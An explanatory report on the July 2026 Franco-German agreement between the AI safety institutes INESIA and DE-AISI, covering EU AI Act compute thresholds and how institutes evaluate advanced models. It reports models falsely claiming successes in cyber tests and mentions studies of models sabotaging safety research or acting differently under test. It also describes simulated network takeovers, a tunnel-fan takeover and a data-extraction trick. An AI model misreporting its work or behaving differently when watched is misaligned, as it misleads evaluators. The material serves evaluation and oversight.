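# Franco-German cooperation on evaluating advanced AI models

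## Why governments test advanced AI models

On 17 July 2026, at a meeting near Bonn, the French and German governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on the safety and security of advanced AI models. An AI safety institute is a public body that runs structured tests, called evaluations, on these models and advises its government on the results. France's institute, INESIA (the national institute for the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence), dates from 2025. Less than six weeks before the meeting, Germany's National Security Council had decided to create its counterpart, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI).

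"Advanced" models here are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, often called frontier models. Two weeks after the meeting, the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies behind these models took effect. The two institutes can only test and advise, and it is unclear how much they can contribute under the agreement to a law that the Commission enforces.

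Governments have reason to test advanced AI models themselves because the models' abilities change quickly and are hard to judge without testing. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take human professionals days. In Germany, the plan for an AI security institute drew wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use that model against the country's financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). To find out whether that worry is justified, a finance ministry can rely on the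 developer's claims or have someone else test the model.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and answer questions for a bank's customers, while a spam filter does only one job. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many other systems. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are.

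Every provider of such a model has some duties under the Act, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers have heavier duties if their models carry "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

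It is hard to decide whether a model matches the best ones in existence, so the Act presumes that it does if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). This total, called training compute, is a crude stand-in for ability, but models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has used the model. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

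The usual estimate fits on one line. In an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation for some large language models of the "dense" type:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which brings the total to six. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those P usually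 counts only the active parameters.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

That is well above the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and a figure 30% lower would still exceed the threshold, at 1.26 × 10^25. Providers may also calculate the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the training run above would take about six weeks.

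The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples that the developer discards. It excludes testing and the compute that went into a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation), so a small model could inherit much of its parent's ability and stay under the threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the top group, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in that group, and the Commission decides.

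In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the compute threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would pass within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). He reported that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. The Commission can change the threshold, and must do so when the state of the art requires it. Until then, the threshold will cover more and more models that are far from the most advanced. A supervisor can use compute to identify which providers have to notify it, but compute is not much help in deciding which of several dozen models could break into a hospital's network.

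### How an evaluation works

Evaluators test advanced AI models for several different things. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when an evaluator sets it a task and gives it every chance to succeed. A behaviour evaluation examines what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In April 2026, for example, AISI published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and on when and why they act against their users' intentions. In a safeguards evaluation, testers try to get around the protections a developer has put on a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own testing, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to trick a model into helping with prohibited hacking), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

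A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its capability, so a high score shows that the model has the ability, but ordinary customers may not be able to use it.

AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and the institute published enough detail to show how it arrived at its figures. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

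The evaluators directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI runs tests of this general kind. The model gets a command line and the programming language Python. It issues a command, reads the output, decides what to try next, and repeats this for a very long time. When the session record grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary the model has written. In the cyber tests, the model learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress.

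A model can act differently each time it tries the same task, so one attempt proves little. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model achieved a complete takeover in three of them, which no model had done before. Across all ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six attempts out of ten. The improvement could be luck on those figures alone, but it is more convincing because the newer version also solved a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed.

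The test network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model would get through good defences. This is a narrower claim than "this AI can hack companies 30% of the time", which is how people tend to repeat such a success rate outside the report.

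Failures need to be interpreted just as carefully. When the earlier version failed at Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A low score can also result from a small token budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran or reanalysed tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models gained the most from large budgets. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

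If INESIA allowed a model 10 million tokens per attempt and DE-AISI allowed 100 million, they could correctly report quite different scores for the same model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results across a range of token budgets and describe the test set-up. To learn much from each other, institutes need to share their tests, tools and settings along with their scores.

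### AI safety institutes

Britain launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, when it hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Atlantic Council noted that the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own within about half a year. By then the EU had also set up the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, with a safety unit. By September 2026, Wählisch's list also included Australia, Canada, France, India, Kenya and South Korea. The institutes vary widely in structure and approach, and they can change course when the government changes. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. Britain's institute has also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

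The founding text for cooperation between AI safety institutes is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Ten countries, including France and Germany, and the EU endorsed it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories praised the creation of such institutes and said they intended to make their testing methods compatible. They listed steps they "may" take: sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, exchanging evaluations or building them together, and setting up shared technical resources. They also wanted an international network. The statement has no deadlines or budget and does not oblige anyone to found an institute, but two institutes can take all the listed steps without legal powers. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*,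 treat DE-AISI as Germany's way of carrying out its Seoul commitment, which would mean that Germany took two years to do so.

Legal powers become important at the enforcement stage, which comes after evaluation and advice. An institute that tests whether a new model can take over a company's network unaided, and how reliably, is evaluating the model. If the model can do it, the institute gives advice by telling ministers and the banking supervisor what the finding means and which weaknesses to fix first. Making the developer strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back is enforcement, which requires a law.

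People often confuse these jobs, partly because one body may do more than one of them. Britain's institute evaluates and advises. It cannot require companies to do anything, as Wählisch points out, and it depends on them to give it access voluntarily. Pralle and colleagues describe DE-AISI's mandate as purely non-regulatory, separate from the work of the AI Office and of the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems sold or used in their country. The Commission can both evaluate general-purpose models and act against their providers. So a worrying result from INESIA or DE-AISI has no legal consequence for a provider until the Commission takes it up, although the provider may choose to fix the problem itself. Wählisch warns Germany that without a formal process for acting on evaluations, the new institute could produce impressive research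 that has no practical effect.

### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

- 2025: France creates INESIA.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. The Commission cannot yet enforce them.
- April 2026: AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete its simulated takeover of a company network.
- 8 June 2026: Germany's National Security Council decides to establish DE-AISI.
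- 17 July 2026: The 26th Franco-German Ministerial Council adopts its conclusions, and the two governments issue a separate joint statement on AI safety and security.
- 24 July 2026: The EU publishes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enters into force three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models take effect, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).
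- 31 August 2026: The German government formally announces the establishment of DE-AISI, whose first staff were already at work early in the month.
- November 2026: The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
- 1 December 2026: In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British institute reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, have solved its hardest simulated network, one in which the designers had planted no deliberate way in.

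## What France and Germany agreed on 17 July 2026

### The meeting in Brühl

The French and German cabinets meet once a year as the Franco-German Ministerial Council to review joint projects and plan new ones. The two countries take turns hosting, as the industry association Silicon Saxony explains, and Germany hosted in 2026. Both the German federal government's account of the day, *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026), and the French Foreign Ministry's *Franco-german cooperation brings tangible improvements to the lives of our fellow citizens* (2026) place the 26th council at Augustusburg Palace in Brühl, a town between Cologne and Bonn.

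AI safety was a minor item that day. Before the cabinets met, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron chaired a separate Defence and Security Council at Nörvenich air base, near Cologne. There they arranged for Germany to take part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time, according to dpa's report *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026). The defence council's own text, the Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026), covers six areas of cooperation. The paragraph on AI safety is in the ministerial council's conclusions instead. The Bundesregierung's list of the day's most important points mentions AI once, as a technology that deserves support, and does not mention AI safety.

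The two governments addressed the subject in that paragraph and in a separate joint statement on AI safety and security issued the same day.

### The AI safety paragraph

The Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026) covers topics from satellite frequencies to apprenticeships in the border regions. It gives AI safety three sentences (62 words in the English version) in the part about society, next to the protection of children online and the Franco-German Youth Office. AI research, computing power and data centres are in the part about competitiveness, and most of the two countries' positions on EU legislation are in a third part. The governments thus presented AI safety as a matter of protecting citizens, largely separate from industrial policy and EU law.

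In the opening sentence, France and Germany promise closer work on AI safety and security through "future collaboration" between INESIA and "its German counterpart". The wording is "future", and the counterpart is unnamed, because Germany had decided to create DE-AISI only weeks earlier and it barely existed in July.

The institutes "will share best practices". For evaluators, these are mostly methods, such as how to set token budgets or detect that a model has cheated. An institute can explain how it tests a model without disclosing what it found. The governments did not commit either institute to share its results or its access to models.

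They also expect the institutes to "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". Capability here means the institutes' own ability to test models. The phrase would cover a seminar, a shared library of test software or an engineer from Paris spending six months in the German institute, which differ widely in cost and usefulness. Germany would presumably benefit most at first, since it was starting from nothing.

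In the closing sentence, the two countries, rather than their institutes, promise to deepen their "institutional cooperation" and "contribute to European efforts in this field". The second promise is the only part of the paragraph that extends beyond France and Germany. "European efforts" could mean the AI Office's supervision of providers, or equally research programmes or joint tests with other governments. Either a conference or a test method that the AI Office adopted would count as a contribution.

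### The joint statement

The separate statement involves more bodies. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes a deal, signed at the council, under which INESIA and DE-AISI will cooperate with the two countries' ministries, including Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. The ministries' involvement could matter because they negotiate EU legislation and control budgets, which makes them better placed than a testing body to turn a technical finding into a government position.

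According to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), the statement covers both AI development and safety. Some projects were already in preparation to give the two countries a shared voice in the global AI market. The partnership is also meant to complement and deepen existing frameworks, including those of the EU and the UN. MLex's summary contains nothing about evaluations of particular models. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce published, is similar but more explicit about one purpose, which is for governments to keep an expert understanding of what the models can do.

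### Whether the agreement concerns enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect sixteen days after the council, but little in the agreement's wording suggests that it was meant as preparation for enforcement. The Council conclusions do not name the Act, and MLex's summary of the joint statement mentions neither the Act nor enforcement. The closest phrases are the promise to contribute to "European efforts" and the aim of complementing EU frameworks. Complementing a framework could mean helping the authority in charge of it or working separately from that authority.

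This silence is hard to attribute to the usual vagueness of diplomatic texts, because the same conclusions deal at some length with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. France and Germany declare themselves strongly committed to its "full enforcement" where it protects minors. They ask the Commission to update its guidelines on risks to elections, and encourage it to make "full and active use" of its powers as direct supervisor of the largest platforms and search engines. The governments asked for nothing regarding the comparable role that the Commission was about to gain over providers of general-purpose AI models.

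On 9 July the French AI safety organisation CeSIA sent an open letter to the Commission's president with six other European organisations, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. The letter urged the Commission to enforce the rules diligently, as CeSIA recalled in its newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures*. France and Germany, the EU's two largest member states, could easily have added a sentence of support eight days later, but they did not. This does not prove that they opposed enforcement, but any help the institutes give the Commission will depend on later decisions, because the governments did not promise it in July.

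### Missing details

Neither the conclusions nor the press summaries of the joint statement mention a budget, staff, a deadline or a joint test. Nor do they mention rules for sharing confidential results, or a duty to publish anything. Some other subjects in the conclusions received more precise treatment:

| Subject | Who acts | What they will do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | INESIA and "its German counterpart" | Share best practices, exchange knowledge and expertise | None given |
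| Protecting minors online | The German youth media agency BzKJ and the French media regulator ARCOM | Hold a regular high-level exchange of experts | None given |
| Breakthrough innovation | The German agency SPRIND and a planned French agency | Launch joint challenges under an agreed roadmap | Announced the same day |
| European Frontier AI initiative | France, Germany and a third EU country | Set up the bodies that will run it | "Very short term"; third country before the end of summer |

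The most telling comparison is with the innovation agencies, where the governments agreed on a roadmap and a form of joint work even though one partner, the French one, was also still missing. DE-AISI's newness can explain why the AI safety paragraph has no test results, but not why it has no plan.

Two days before the council, *France-Allemagne* (Maurice, 2026), a paper for the French think tank Ifri, recommended turning the Ministerial Council into a real instrument of strategic steering, with priorities, follow-up and measurable results. The AI safety paragraph sets a priority but provides for neither follow-up nor measurable results. Both governments could truthfully report that they had carried it out if the institutes held two video calls a year.

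Of all these gaps, the lack of rules on confidential results probably matters most. If INESIA found that a new model could get past a type of defence that German banks use, DE-AISI would want to know at once, with enough technical detail to repeat the test. But those details could also show an attacker what to do, and INESIA may have promised the developer confidentiality in return for access to the model. Unless the institutes agree beforehand who may see which details, they will have to negotiate this during an emergency. Even if INESIA may show a result to DE-AISI, neither institute is automatically allowed to show it to the Commission's AI Office.

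National security could complicate this further. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) set out the two governments' shared approach to technology policy a month before the council. It excludes defence and national security, on the ground that the EU Treaty leaves these areas to the member states alone. Tests of hacking ability border on national security, and Germany's National Security Council made the decision to create DE-AISI. Either government could argue that a particular result is a national matter and keep it from Brussels, and the July paragraph does not rule this out.

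### Follow-up by December 2026

The two institutes have no publicly known joint test or publication from the months after the council. For part of that time, the German side was not ready to produce one. As Wählisch pointed out, in early September the government had not yet decided DE-AISI's mandate, its relationship with other agencies or what would happen if its researchers found a serious risk. DE-AISI's planned tasks already included working with international partners toward common standards, so the exchange with INESIA at least fits its programme.

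The Franco-German Forum for the Future could help move the work forward. The digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger for Germany and Anne Le Hénanff for France, launched it in Paris on 17 June, partly to help carry out the Ministerial Council's decisions on digital policy. But AI safety is not among its initial tasks. BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), a page of the German digital ministry, lists these as a catalogue of "sovereign alternatives" for public buyers of digital products and a method for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses.

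Research cooperation has moved faster. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science, signed an agreement on 18 June to create a joint centre. It will study secure and trustworthy AI in line with European standards, and the partners planned to build up its offices and structures from July, according to DFKI (2026). In the conclusions, the two governments promise to deepen the existing work of DFKI and Inria and extend it to other EU countries. The centre could develop methods that both evaluation institutes later use, but a research centre does not do their job, which includes testing a commercial model in the few days around its release.

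### Lighter rules and a European laboratory

The governments devoted far more of the conclusions to building European AI and reducing regulation than to AI safety. They want "more ambition" in the negotiations on the EU's remaining Omnibus packages, laws that each simplify several existing ones, and especially on the digital package. A high-level Franco-German working group is to help conclude these talks quickly. The governments also expect the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of its digital rules, to reduce paperwork noticeably, especially for start-ups and smaller companies. They want future laws to strictly limit unnecessary new burdens.

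France and Germany had held this position for about a year. In their August 2025 economic agenda, they announced a joint proposal to simplify EU law, "in particular regarding AI, cyber and data policy", as Agence Europe reported. At a summit in Berlin that November, they called for targeted changes to EU digital legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin agree to call for targeted adjustments*. Their reason is competitiveness. According to the German government, Merz spoke at the July press conference of "encouraging innovation" and of a "significant reduction in bureaucracy".

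The two governments want European models because they depend on foreign ones. In June the United States suspended access to Anthropic's latest models. The following week, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, French and German ministers presented sovereignty as the answer, as Davies (2026) reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*. In the conclusions, the governments define digital sovereignty as a stronger capacity to act independently, combined with open markets and cooperation with trusted partners. Their main example of how to achieve this is the European Frontier AI initiative, which they want to support with computing power, talent, research and investment. They also want to become much less dependent on technology suppliers from outside Europe.

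The governments' push for deregulation is compatible with safety testing. Evaluations by an institute without regulatory powers add no legal duties for companies. The relief that the governments request is also aimed mainly at small firms, whereas the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to only a handful of leading providers, as CeSIA points out.

The two aims would conflict if the institutes found something that called for stricter rules or a slower release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, with more time for testing and oversight. Heine (2026) reports in *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA* that Germany rejected a pause that would mean falling behind, which gives some indication of where it stands.

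On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is probably the July initiative under a slightly different name, with seven countries instead of the three foreseen in the conclusions. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion, which may include the public contribution, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

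If EFAI places a model above the compute threshold on the EU market, it will become a provider with the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic. INESIA and DE-AISI might have to test a model that their governments helped pay for, and the Commission would have to supervise a laboratory it helped launch.

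## INESIA, the French institute

INESIA, which would do the French share of such testing, is a network of four older public bodies: ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency), Inria (the research institute), LNE (the national laboratory for measurement and testing) and PEReN (a team of data specialists who help regulators examine online platforms). The government launched it on 31 January 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation (LNE, 2025).

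Two government departments steer the network. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) handles industrial policy at the economy ministry. They will not always want the same thing. If INESIA found a serious weakness in a model from Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, the SGDSN would want a quick fix, while the DGE might also worry about Mistral's sales.

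### A network instead of an authority

Some in France had wanted a larger institution. After the first AI safety institutes appeared in late 2023, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne warned that France was now behind. Its paper *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* proposed an authority that would rigorously evaluate the most advanced AI and help companies manage their risks. As a first step, it proposed that France set up an evaluation centre in 2024 to bring together the bodies already working on the subject. INESIA looks much like that centre, though it was set up slightly later than proposed. In December 2026 it was still a network, and France had not expanded it into an authority.

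France claimed to have an AI safety institute before it launched INESIA. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* says France was the first EU member state to join the international network of such institutes. In December 2024 Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, reasoned in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024) that France was the only EU country in the network and "thus" the only one with an institute. The prime minister, François Bayrou, later called INESIA a first in Europe in his foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). That is true only if "Europe" means the EU, because Britain's institute was over a year older.

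Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the government set up INESIA to let its members work together under a common strategy, without creating a new legal entity. Inria had held agreements with each of the other three members for several years and had worked with them on AI evaluation for more than a year, so they could start at once.

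INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, own computers or sign contracts. If a developer wants a confidentiality agreement before giving INESIA access to a model, one of the members or the French state has to sign it. The agreement would have to specify whether the other members may see the results. The July agreement left a similar confidentiality problem open between France and Germany.

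### What the members contribute

ANSSI knows how attackers work and which French systems most need protection. It is a member of INESIA and part of the SGDSN, one of the two departments that steer the institute. In February 2025, ANSSI led a joint analysis of the cyber risks of AI, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), to which Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Canada's cyber centre co-signed the English version. French and German officials had therefore signed a common text on AI security 17 months before the council in Brühl, although the work analysed risks and did not test models.

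LNE has worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so much of this experience is with narrower systems than the models that now worry governments. The habits of a measurement laboratory are still useful, such as repeating a test until the margin of error is known, keeping test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and describing the procedure precisely enough for another laboratory to get the same result.

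Inria contributes its own researchers. It also coordinates the research part of the national AI strategy, which includes nine university-led AI clusters, and can draw in specialists whom no testing body would employ full-time. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, told Inria that teams around the world were studying evaluation "without an organized movement" while new models came out every month. He also argued that a public research institute is neutral and can work with everyone.

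PEReN specialises in examining software from the outside. Companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb do not normally show regulators the code that sets prices or ranks offers, so an examiner can send the service many slightly different requests and infer the rules from the answers. RegalIA, an Inria project that works with PEReN, has built tools for this since 2020. An evaluator who can reach a commercial AI model only through its public interface has much the same problem, except that the model's answers vary more.

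Early plans for joint work were broad. Around the time of the Paris summit, Inria and LNE were preparing a public ranking of how well language models perform in French, together with the national AI coordination office, the supercomputing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face. One of its tests used questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. A ranking like this helps a ministry choose a model for writing letters, but it does not show whether the model could attack a computer network.

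### The work programme

INESIA's planned regulatory role was also broad at first. Le Voyer told Inria that INESIA differed from other AI safety institutes because it worked within the AI Act and covered every kind of AI system the Act regulates. It was to supply measures, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which cover requirements such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency.

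Those articles apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities generally enforce them. A different chapter of the Act sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. So at its launch, INESIA offered much clearer help to regulators in France and its neighbours than to the AI Office.

By December 2026 the emphasis had moved to advanced models and national security. INESIA held a scientific day on the evaluation and security of AI on 7 December, and ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes four lines of work:

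- Cybersecurity: how much AI models can contribute to an attack on an information system.
- AI agents: models that act on their own over many steps. ANSSI's description repeats the one for cybersecurity word for word, probably by mistake.
- Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks: how much sensitive knowledge models share. The tests cover biology and chemistry.
- Manipulation of information: how models position themselves on narratives in public debate.

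This list overlaps heavily with the dangers that providers of the most capable models should assess under the EU's code of practice, namely cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. INESIA has therefore become more relevant to the Commission's task than it was at its launch, but it still mainly serves the French state. According to ANSSI, all of the work is meant to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. It informs security recommendations, including for the use of AI agents, and supports the detection of foreign disinformation. ANSSI adds that the work supports the AI Act at European level, but does not specify how results would reach the AI Office.

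For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods, follow up on the diagnosis of AI incidents and work more closely with other French evaluators. It wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning French experts who can attack a model to find its weaknesses without depending on foreign companies. It also wants more technical cooperation with the international network of institutes. This would presumably include DE-AISI, but ANSSI does not mention Germany.

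### The Linux kernel and the road tunnel

On the day of the event, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. Advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks, and the three organisations wanted to know what this means for national security. These abilities could help defenders find weaknesses quickly.

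Three of the tests described in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) stand out. One concerned flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Another involved a forged signature, presumably a digital one used to prove that a message or software update is genuine. In the third, models took control of the fans in a replica of a road tunnel. The tests seem to match the three abilities that ANSSI lists (code, mathematics and technical tasks).

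The tunnel test has the clearest link to public safety. Fans clear smoke when a vehicle burns, so an attacker who stopped or reversed them during a fire could kill people. Evaluators use replicas because testing this in a tunnel full of drivers would be irresponsible. In the first British test of industrial control systems, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, which left open whether models could operate industrial equipment once they reached it. The takeover of the tunnel fans shows that they can. How much this would help an attacker depends on their initial access and on the defences around the real equipment.

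Boero sums up the models as equally impressive and error-prone. They still reported successes they had not achieved. For example, a model might report a serious flaw in the kernel when the code was sound.

An evaluator who believes false claims like this will overstate what the model can do. Evaluators can check all three tasks without relying on the model's account. They can run the supposed attack on a copy of the kernel, test the forged signature with the standard verification program, and watch whether the fan turns or stops.

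How much time a model's false claims waste depends on how easy they are to check. Suppose a model reports 40 flaws, of which four are real, and an engineer needs half a day to check each report. The engineer spends 20 days finding four flaws, or five days per flaw. If a program can test each report in a few minutes, the 36 false ones waste almost no time. False claims would hardly slow down an attacker with such a program, so they are less reassuring than they first appear.

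The finding could also help the AI Office, which receives results from providers' own evaluations and needs to know whether anyone independently confirmed the reported successes and failures. A French test procedure that reliably catches false claims would be useful to the Office even if the Commission never saw its results for any model.

### A tool for finding personal data in models

Also on 7 December, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN released the first version of PANAME with the data protection authority CNIL. PANAME is a free, open-source software library for checking whether an AI model has retained personal data from its training (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Three of its four makers belong to INESIA, but they did not present it as an INESIA product.

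Lausson recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reveal data. After many repetitions, the model stopped repeating the word and began to reproduce passages from its training text, some of which contained people's contact details.

Waiting for a model to blurt something out is a crude test, because a model can retain a phone number without ever volunteering it. Researchers can also measure how strongly the model prefers the true number to made-up ones. They give it the sentence that precedes the number, have it assign a probability to every possible completion, and rank the completions from most to least likely. A common measure, called exposure, is

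exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank)

where N is the number of possible completions and rank is the position of the true one. Take a four-digit office extension, which has 10,000 possibilities. If the model has learned nothing about it, the true extension will land somewhere in the list at random. At position 5,000, the exposure is log₂(10,000/5,000) = 1. If the true extension comes first, the exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, and the chance of that happening by luck is one in 10,000.

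This measurement requires the model's probabilities. Anyone can obtain them for a model whose weights are public, but many commercial services do not reveal them in full, so an outside tester may need the provider's help.

CNIL's part in PANAME matters because CNIL, unlike INESIA, enforces the EU's data protection law in France and can fine companies. If a company has its European headquarters in another EU country, such as Ireland, that country's data protection authority normally takes the lead. Even so, evidence that a model leaks personal data can have legal consequences without action by the AI Office. No French regulator has a comparable power to act on evidence of a model's hacking ability.

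### Inria's research programme

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation, to assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The money is part of France 2030, the state's investment plan, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Inria runs the programme as a "programme agency", which means it organises national research on digital technology beyond its own laboratories.

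The programme appears to be the one Le Voyer announced at INESIA's launch. He said then that one of the network's missions was to consolidate a research programme that Inria would lead as programme agency and that would involve the whole French scientific community. If so, it is INESIA's research arm, led by Inria, and it took about 20 months to start.

€13.5 million would pay for about 135 years of work, or 27 researchers for five years, if each costs roughly €100,000 a year in total. That is enough to make progress on open questions, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it detects signs of a test. But it leaves little for computing, and large tests of advanced models are expensive. The private partners in the EFAI laboratory have committed about 60 times as much to building European AI.

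### Advantages and weaknesses of the design

The best argument for the network is that France already had the specialists. A new agency would have had to recruit them from ANSSI or Inria, or outbid technology companies for them, and would have spent its first year on offices and contracts. The government presented INESIA from the start as a way to bring together existing bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). InDiplomacy quoted Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, as saying that it would "help us to understand intelligence models to build trust". The tunnel test also supports pooling specialists, because it needed people who understand industrial equipment as well as people who understand language models, and few young institutes employ both.

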